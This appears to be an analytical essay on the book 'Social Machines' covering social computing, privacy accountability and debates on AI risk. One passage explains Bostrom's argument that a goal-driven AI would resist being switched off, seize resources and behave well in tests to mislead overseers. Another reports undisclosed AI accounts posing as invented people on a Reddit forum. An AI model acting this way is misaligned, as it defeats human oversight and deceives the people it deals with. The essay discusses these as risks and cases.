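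Far more people have such conversations now than when the book came out. OpenAI said at its DevDay conference in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Alphabet reported 650 million monthly users for Google's Gemini app that month. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who use a service only once or twice a month. Neither total shows what the company does with the conversations.

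Hendler warned about who would use people's data, and that can change after they have handed it over. IBM, for example, bought companies that held patients' records and later sold its health data business to a private equity firm. A chatbot company could be sold in the same way, along with its users' conversations. Mulvehill's advice to be well informed about AI helps only a little here, because even an expert on how a chatbot works can't foresee who will own the company in a few years.

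### Large online collaborations

People also supply computers with knowledge deliberately, or at least through some work. According to the publisher's summary, Hendler and Mulvehill explain how non-programmers contribute to machine intelligence. The summary also describes changing attitudes to cooperative work on the Web, especially among younger people, as critical to the future of Web applications. In a talk on social machines, Hendler used reCAPTCHA, Galaxy Zoo and Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots as examples.

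Haynes explains how the original reCAPTCHA worked. Google was scanning old books, and its software could not read some of the words. When a website visitor had to prove that they were human, reCAPTCHA displayed two words. The first had a known answer, so a correct response showed that the visitor was probably a person. The second was one of the words that Google's software could not read. Since people are good at reading words, the visitor's answer was a plausible guess, and reCAPTCHA showed the same word to several people until a consensus emerged.

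The design is clever because the computer does the scanning, distributes the words and compares the answers, while people do only the part it can't. It works only while software reads worse than people do. Haynes calls it "purely exploitative", because digitising books had nothing to do with what its users needed. Typing the first word at least helped keep spam off the websites they were visiting, but they got nothing in return for typing the second.

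Galaxy Zoo volunteers classify pictures of galaxies for astronomers. The work is about as simple as reading a blurred word for reCAPTCHA, but the volunteers know what it is for. Bit by Bit's *Further commentary* draws the same contrast, noting that reCAPTCHA raised ethical questions because its users did not know how their data was being used. Both systems produced useful results, so good results alone can't show whether a social machine treats its members fairly.

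Money can also motivate people to take part in such a system. In 2009 DARPA challenged teams to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered payments for looking for balloons and for recruiting others to look. It began with four members, and Haynes reports that it had more than 5,000 when it found the last balloon, less than ten hours later. This is impressive evidence of how fast people can organise themselves online, but a balloon sighting is easier to verify than most of what people write on the Web.

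Wikipedia's software looks for edits that seem to be vandalism, and its editors can undo one another's changes. Contributors largely write the rules on what counts as vandalism, what a bot may do about it and who settles a dispute when the bot is wrong. reCAPTCHA's users never had a chance to write such rules. Hendler and Berners-Lee expected in 2009 that different communities would need different rules. Judging by Wikipedia, communities also seem to need people willing to spend time maintaining those rules.

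Social networks give their users much less say. Haynes describes a 2014 study in which researchers from Cornell University, working with Facebook, tried to change the emotions of 689,000 users. They relied on the fine print of Facebook's data-use policy instead of asking for consent. The dating site OKCupid then boasted that it had deliberately matched people who seemed ill-suited, and the pairs got on quite well. Haynes suggests that this should make customers wonder about the site's matching algorithm.

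The software in those experiments influenced how people dealt with each other, but more recently researchers have used software to take a person's place. In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there for months without telling its members. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

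Hendler and Mulvehill had expected such encounters. Members of Change My View go there to have their opinions challenged, so the same comments might persuade far fewer people elsewhere. The comparison also depends on the forum's other commenters being human, which is hard to verify given that the researchers' own accounts passed as people there for months.

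## The book's warnings and how reviewers received it

Chapter 8 of *Social Machines* opens with the fear that people will be dominated by cognitive computing systems, which search, match and interpret large amounts of text and data. The people who ran the AI accounts on Change My View, however, could shut them down whenever they liked.

The chapter cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in December 2014 that AI could end the human race. Nobody can measure how likely this is in the way IBM measured Watson's accuracy, so the case for it depends on expert opinion and argument. The chapter also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and two computer scientists who thought other dangers deserved more attention.

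### Bostrom's worry and five nearer dangers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If engineers built a machine as good as they are at designing AI, it could help design a better one, which would be even better at designing AI, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

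Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't make paperclips when off, and a reason to acquire as much money, energy and material as it could. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons. A clever enough machine would also recognise the advantage of behaving well while people could still stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

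Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. For some problems, the work needed to solve them grows so quickly with their size that even an enormous computer can solve only small cases. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could improve itself forever, but human brains face the same limits, so it is a weak reason to expect the improvement to stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that self-design might still lead to "significant jumps" in ability, and they wanted computer scientists to keep studying the loss of control even if they thought the risk very small and distant.

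They were more worried about five nearer dangers. One was ordinary programming errors, which are harder to rule out in a system that learns from data, especially when it faces a situation its designers did not foresee. Another was cyberattacks, since attackers can change how the system behaves by tampering with its training data. They also thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and median wages.

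Dietterich and Horvitz named a fourth danger after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water. A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible, for example, might drive at 125 miles an hour. The two regarded many stories about runaway superintelligence as variations on this theme. Their remedy was to build systems that work out what people intend and ask when unsure. But Bostrom's paperclip maker could understand what its builders meant and still go on making paperclips, because it need not share their goals.

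Chapter 8 also cites Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), which describes a similar problem. A robot receives a casual order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place. It runs in circles because its weak duty to obey exactly balances its strong drive to protect itself.

The remaining danger, shared autonomy, matters most to Hendler and Mulvehill's argument for human–machine teams. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to airline accidents in which pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding what the aircraft was doing. A person who hasn't been following closely can make things worse by stepping in. Keeping a doctor or pilot involved is therefore not much of a safeguard unless the system tells them what they need to know in time.

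The publisher promised that Hendler and Mulvehill would evaluate both the "utopian claims" and the "dystopian counterclaims" about AI. In the debate between Bostrom and his critics, Hendler's views in interviews were close to those of Dietterich and Horvitz. In Emerj's *Fear Not, AI May Be Our New Best Partners in Creative Solutions*, he considered it odd to ask Hawking's question about machines evolving to take over human roles when the technology was nowhere near conscious. This doesn't really answer Bostrom, whose paperclip maker needs to plan well but doesn't need to be conscious.

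Hendler worried about autonomous weapons because they meant "computers being put in places where human judgment is still really needed". He gave the example of a Soviet officer in 1983 whose computer reported an American missile launch. The officer saw none of the other warning signs he would have expected, so he did not act on the report. The case is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons. It also shows that this person needs other information to check the computer against, as the officer had.

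### Surveillance, isolation and filter bubbles

Most of the other dangers in the chapter's notes do not require superintelligence. Hendler and Mulvehill cite George Orwell's *1984*, an article on the security of public Wi-Fi, and a project that used video and sensors to monitor elderly people in care. The monitoring project shows why surveillance is hard to oppose in general, because the same camera that detects when someone with dementia has fallen also records everything else that person does.

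They also cite an email that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, sent to employees in February 2016. A court had ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that removed the limit on passcode guesses. Cook called this "a dangerous precedent that threatens everyone's civil liberties", since software that opened one phone could open others. The FBI dropped the case in March, after an outside party unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel a company to do this.

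On isolation, the chapter cites a 2009 Pew Research Center survey, *Social Isolation and New Technology*. It found, fairly reassuringly, that Americans who used mobile phones and the internet tended to have larger and more varied circles of people to confide in. The survey can't show that the technology caused this, since sociable people may have had more use for a phone. It also long predates chatbots that people could confide in.

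The chapter's evidence on filter bubbles is better. Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* argued that personalised websites narrow what people see by showing them more of what they already like. In *Measuring online social bubbles* (2015), Nikolov and colleagues tested part of this idea with records of web clicks from Indiana University's network. The records covered more than 100,000 people between October 2006 and May 2010. After the researchers removed automated traffic, they had about 106 million clicks that led from a search engine, social media site or email service to another website.

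They measured diversity with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of clicks that went to a particular site, and the sum runs over all the sites. H is 0 if every click goes to the same site and 5 if the clicks are spread evenly over 32 sites. In one of the paper's examples, 50 links that one person clicked in a search engine had an entropy of 5.1, as diverse as about 34 equally popular sites. Fifty links that one Twitter user shared had an entropy of 3.1, equivalent to about nine sites.

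Larger samples tend to contain more sites, so Nikolov and colleagues compared equal numbers of clicks from each source, 50,000 a month for all sites and 1,000 for news. In both cases, social media led people to a significantly narrower range of sites than search did, and the gap hardly changed over the period. The click records did not identify individuals, so a community could have had narrow habits while its members did not. To check this, the researchers examined AOL search logs and about 1.3 billion Twitter posts, and found that the diversity of a group's sources correlated closely with the diversity of its members' sources.

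The study is strong evidence that people reached fewer sites through social media, but weaker evidence that they met fewer opinions, because Nikolov and colleagues counted sites and ignored political slant. A reader can find opposing views in one newspaper or the same view on ten websites. The study also can't separate the effect of a site's algorithm from the effect of users' friends, who tend to share their interests. A Facebook study that the paper discusses found that people's friends, Facebook's algorithm and their own choices together reduced their exposure to politically opposing news by more than 25% for conservatives and nearly 50% for liberals, compared with a random selection of news, which few people read offline either.

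In *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018), some of the same researchers again found that social media traffic was more concentrated than search traffic, but that the differences between platforms were smaller for news sites. The smaller differences weaken the political version of the worry, which is mostly about news.

### Information accountability

Eight years before the book, Hendler co-wrote *Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson, Berners-Lee et al., 2008), which proposed a remedy for the misuse of personal data. It argued that privacy law should focus less on who can see information and more on what they do with it. Daniel Weitzner had given the basic reason in *Beyond Secrecy* (2007), which is that much of the data that can harm people is already available.

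In the 2008 paper, Weitzner and colleagues imagine Alice, whose three-year-old has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the Web and joins support groups for parents. When she is later rejected for a job, she suspects that a background check marked her as likely to have high health costs. Weitzner and colleagues think the harm came from the employer's decision, whereas the usual approach would ask whether the bookshop or the search engine should have kept her data secret. Alice may be happy for people to know about her interest in the illness, and having to hide it would cut her off from other parents.

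Their model is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 American law. Credit bureaus may collect and analyse a lot of financial data, but others may use the resulting reports only for certain purposes, such as lending and hiring, not for marketing. People can see their own records and demand corrections. A lender or employer who turns someone down because of a report has to identify the data behind the decision.

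To extend this to the Web, Weitzner and colleagues wanted computers to log how people used data, a common language for stating the rules, and software that could compare the logs with the rules. A hospital could then ask whether it was allowed to use a record for a given purpose, and an investigator could later check whether the hospital had used it that way.

The main objection is that accountability comes after the harm and works only against people who can be caught. Alice only suspects why she didn't get the job. If an interviewer searched for her name online and said nothing, she has no record to challenge. Suppose an employer expects to save $20,000 by rejecting her and has a 1% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $2 million for the employer to lose money, on average, by discriminating.

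The proposal also requires organisations to keep data and logs that they might otherwise delete, which thieves can then steal. In 2017 hackers took the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the credit bureaus that the 1970 law regulates. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military, who are unlikely to stand trial. Rules on how lenders may use a credit report do nothing to stop such hackers. Hendler warned in 2016 that hostile organisations would want people's data.

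Weitzner and colleagues conceded that making misuse visible does not guarantee compliance, but argued that no law achieves perfect compliance and that most people follow most rules because they know there may be consequences. Their argument is fair for employers and hospitals, which have reputations to lose and can be located and taken to court.

The proposal became more modest over time. The 2008 paper presented accountability as an alternative to secrecy and declared that encryption could no longer protect privacy. Three years later, in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues described accountability as a complement to preventive measures. The Apple dispute supports the later view, since the phone's encryption worked well enough that the FBI went to court. Weitzner has also opposed giving governments access to all data and communications, arguing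 that it would make everyone less secure.

Feigenbaum and colleagues also tried to define the term, calling someone accountable under a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some positive probability that they are or could be punished. Nobody has to know who the violator is. A website could, for example, take a deposit from anonymous users and keep it when they break a rule. But any positive probability is enough, so an employer with one chance in a million of paying a fine would count as accountable to Alice and still have little reason to treat her fairly.

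### How the warnings stand now

The fear of losing control of AI has become much more common among people who work on it. In February 2026, several hundred researchers, investors and campaigners critical of AI met in New Delhi. When a moderator asked who thought there was at least a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of AI, almost everyone raised a hand, as Peer (2026) reports in *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw*. The attendees were not a random sample of experts, so the vote is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes. But some eminent researchers are also worried. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that major risks could appear within five to ten years, as Fortune (2025) reported.

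Others still hold a middle position. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argued that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. It relied partly on now-outdated evidence that AI progress had slowed.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that however fast AI capabilities advance, the effects will arrive only as fast as people adopt the technology and institutions adapt to it. They want governments to concentrate on making society more resilient. Their middle position is more useful than "somewhere in between" because it includes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

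In 2015, Horvitz and Dietterich saw surprisingly little progress towards general intelligence. Horvitz's view has since shifted somewhat. In 2024 he wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* that neural networks' capabilities were emerging faster than researchers' understanding of how the networks work.

Hendler has mostly kept to the social dangers. In April 2018 he discussed the challenges AI poses to society and government in a radio interview, the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Prof. James Hendler, Director of the Institute for Data Exploration and Applications* (2018). The following year he wrote an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. ExpertFile's *How are Governments Using Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) reprints parts of it. Hendler warned that governments' misuse of AI could make Orwell's visions more realistic, and that software for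 predicting crime or setting bail could be biased by race or gender. The United States had no government-wide oversight of such systems, so he thought the best protection was to teach the public when their use was appropriate.

Around the beginning of 2024, Hendler told RPI, his university, that the possibility of AI being an existential threat was "near zero". He thought the biggest risks came from unregulated uses such as deepfakes, and he wanted regulation to catch up. His example was a fake video of a bombing at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market and which some people still believed after it was thoroughly debunked. That is a problem for the book's hope that well-informed people will make good decisions, and it may help explain why Hendler now emphasized regulation more.

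Hendler's "near zero" is far from the middle. He could have meant one in a million, in which case he and Bengio disagree about the odds, or one in a hundred, in which case they agree on the odds but disagree about how much to worry. He reasoned that military AI did not yet surpass traditional weapons or still needed humans to deploy it. That describes the weapons of the time, while Bostrom's argument is about later, much more capable systems. Hendler doesn't seem to have published a new estimate since, though he still explains AI to the public. In February 2026 he took listeners' questions on a New York radio station, in WAMC's *Artificial Intelligence with Jim Hendler 2/24/26* (2026).

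### Reception

*Social Machines* seems to have received few independent reviews, if any. The most enthusiastic accounts of it are promotional. Rensselaer's news release of January 2017 repeats much of Apress's October 2016 press release almost word for word, including the authors' quotations and the claim about chess centaurs, so the university's phrase "an independent assessment" is not evidence of what an outside reader thought. The 2018 radio interview gave the book some publicity, but the host organisation belonged to IBM, whose Watson system the book explains.

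Shadbolt and colleagues have given the most substantial scholarly response so far. They objected to the book's use of the term "social machine" but did not address its claims about medicine, chess and privacy. Hendler and Mulvehill do not appear to have replied.
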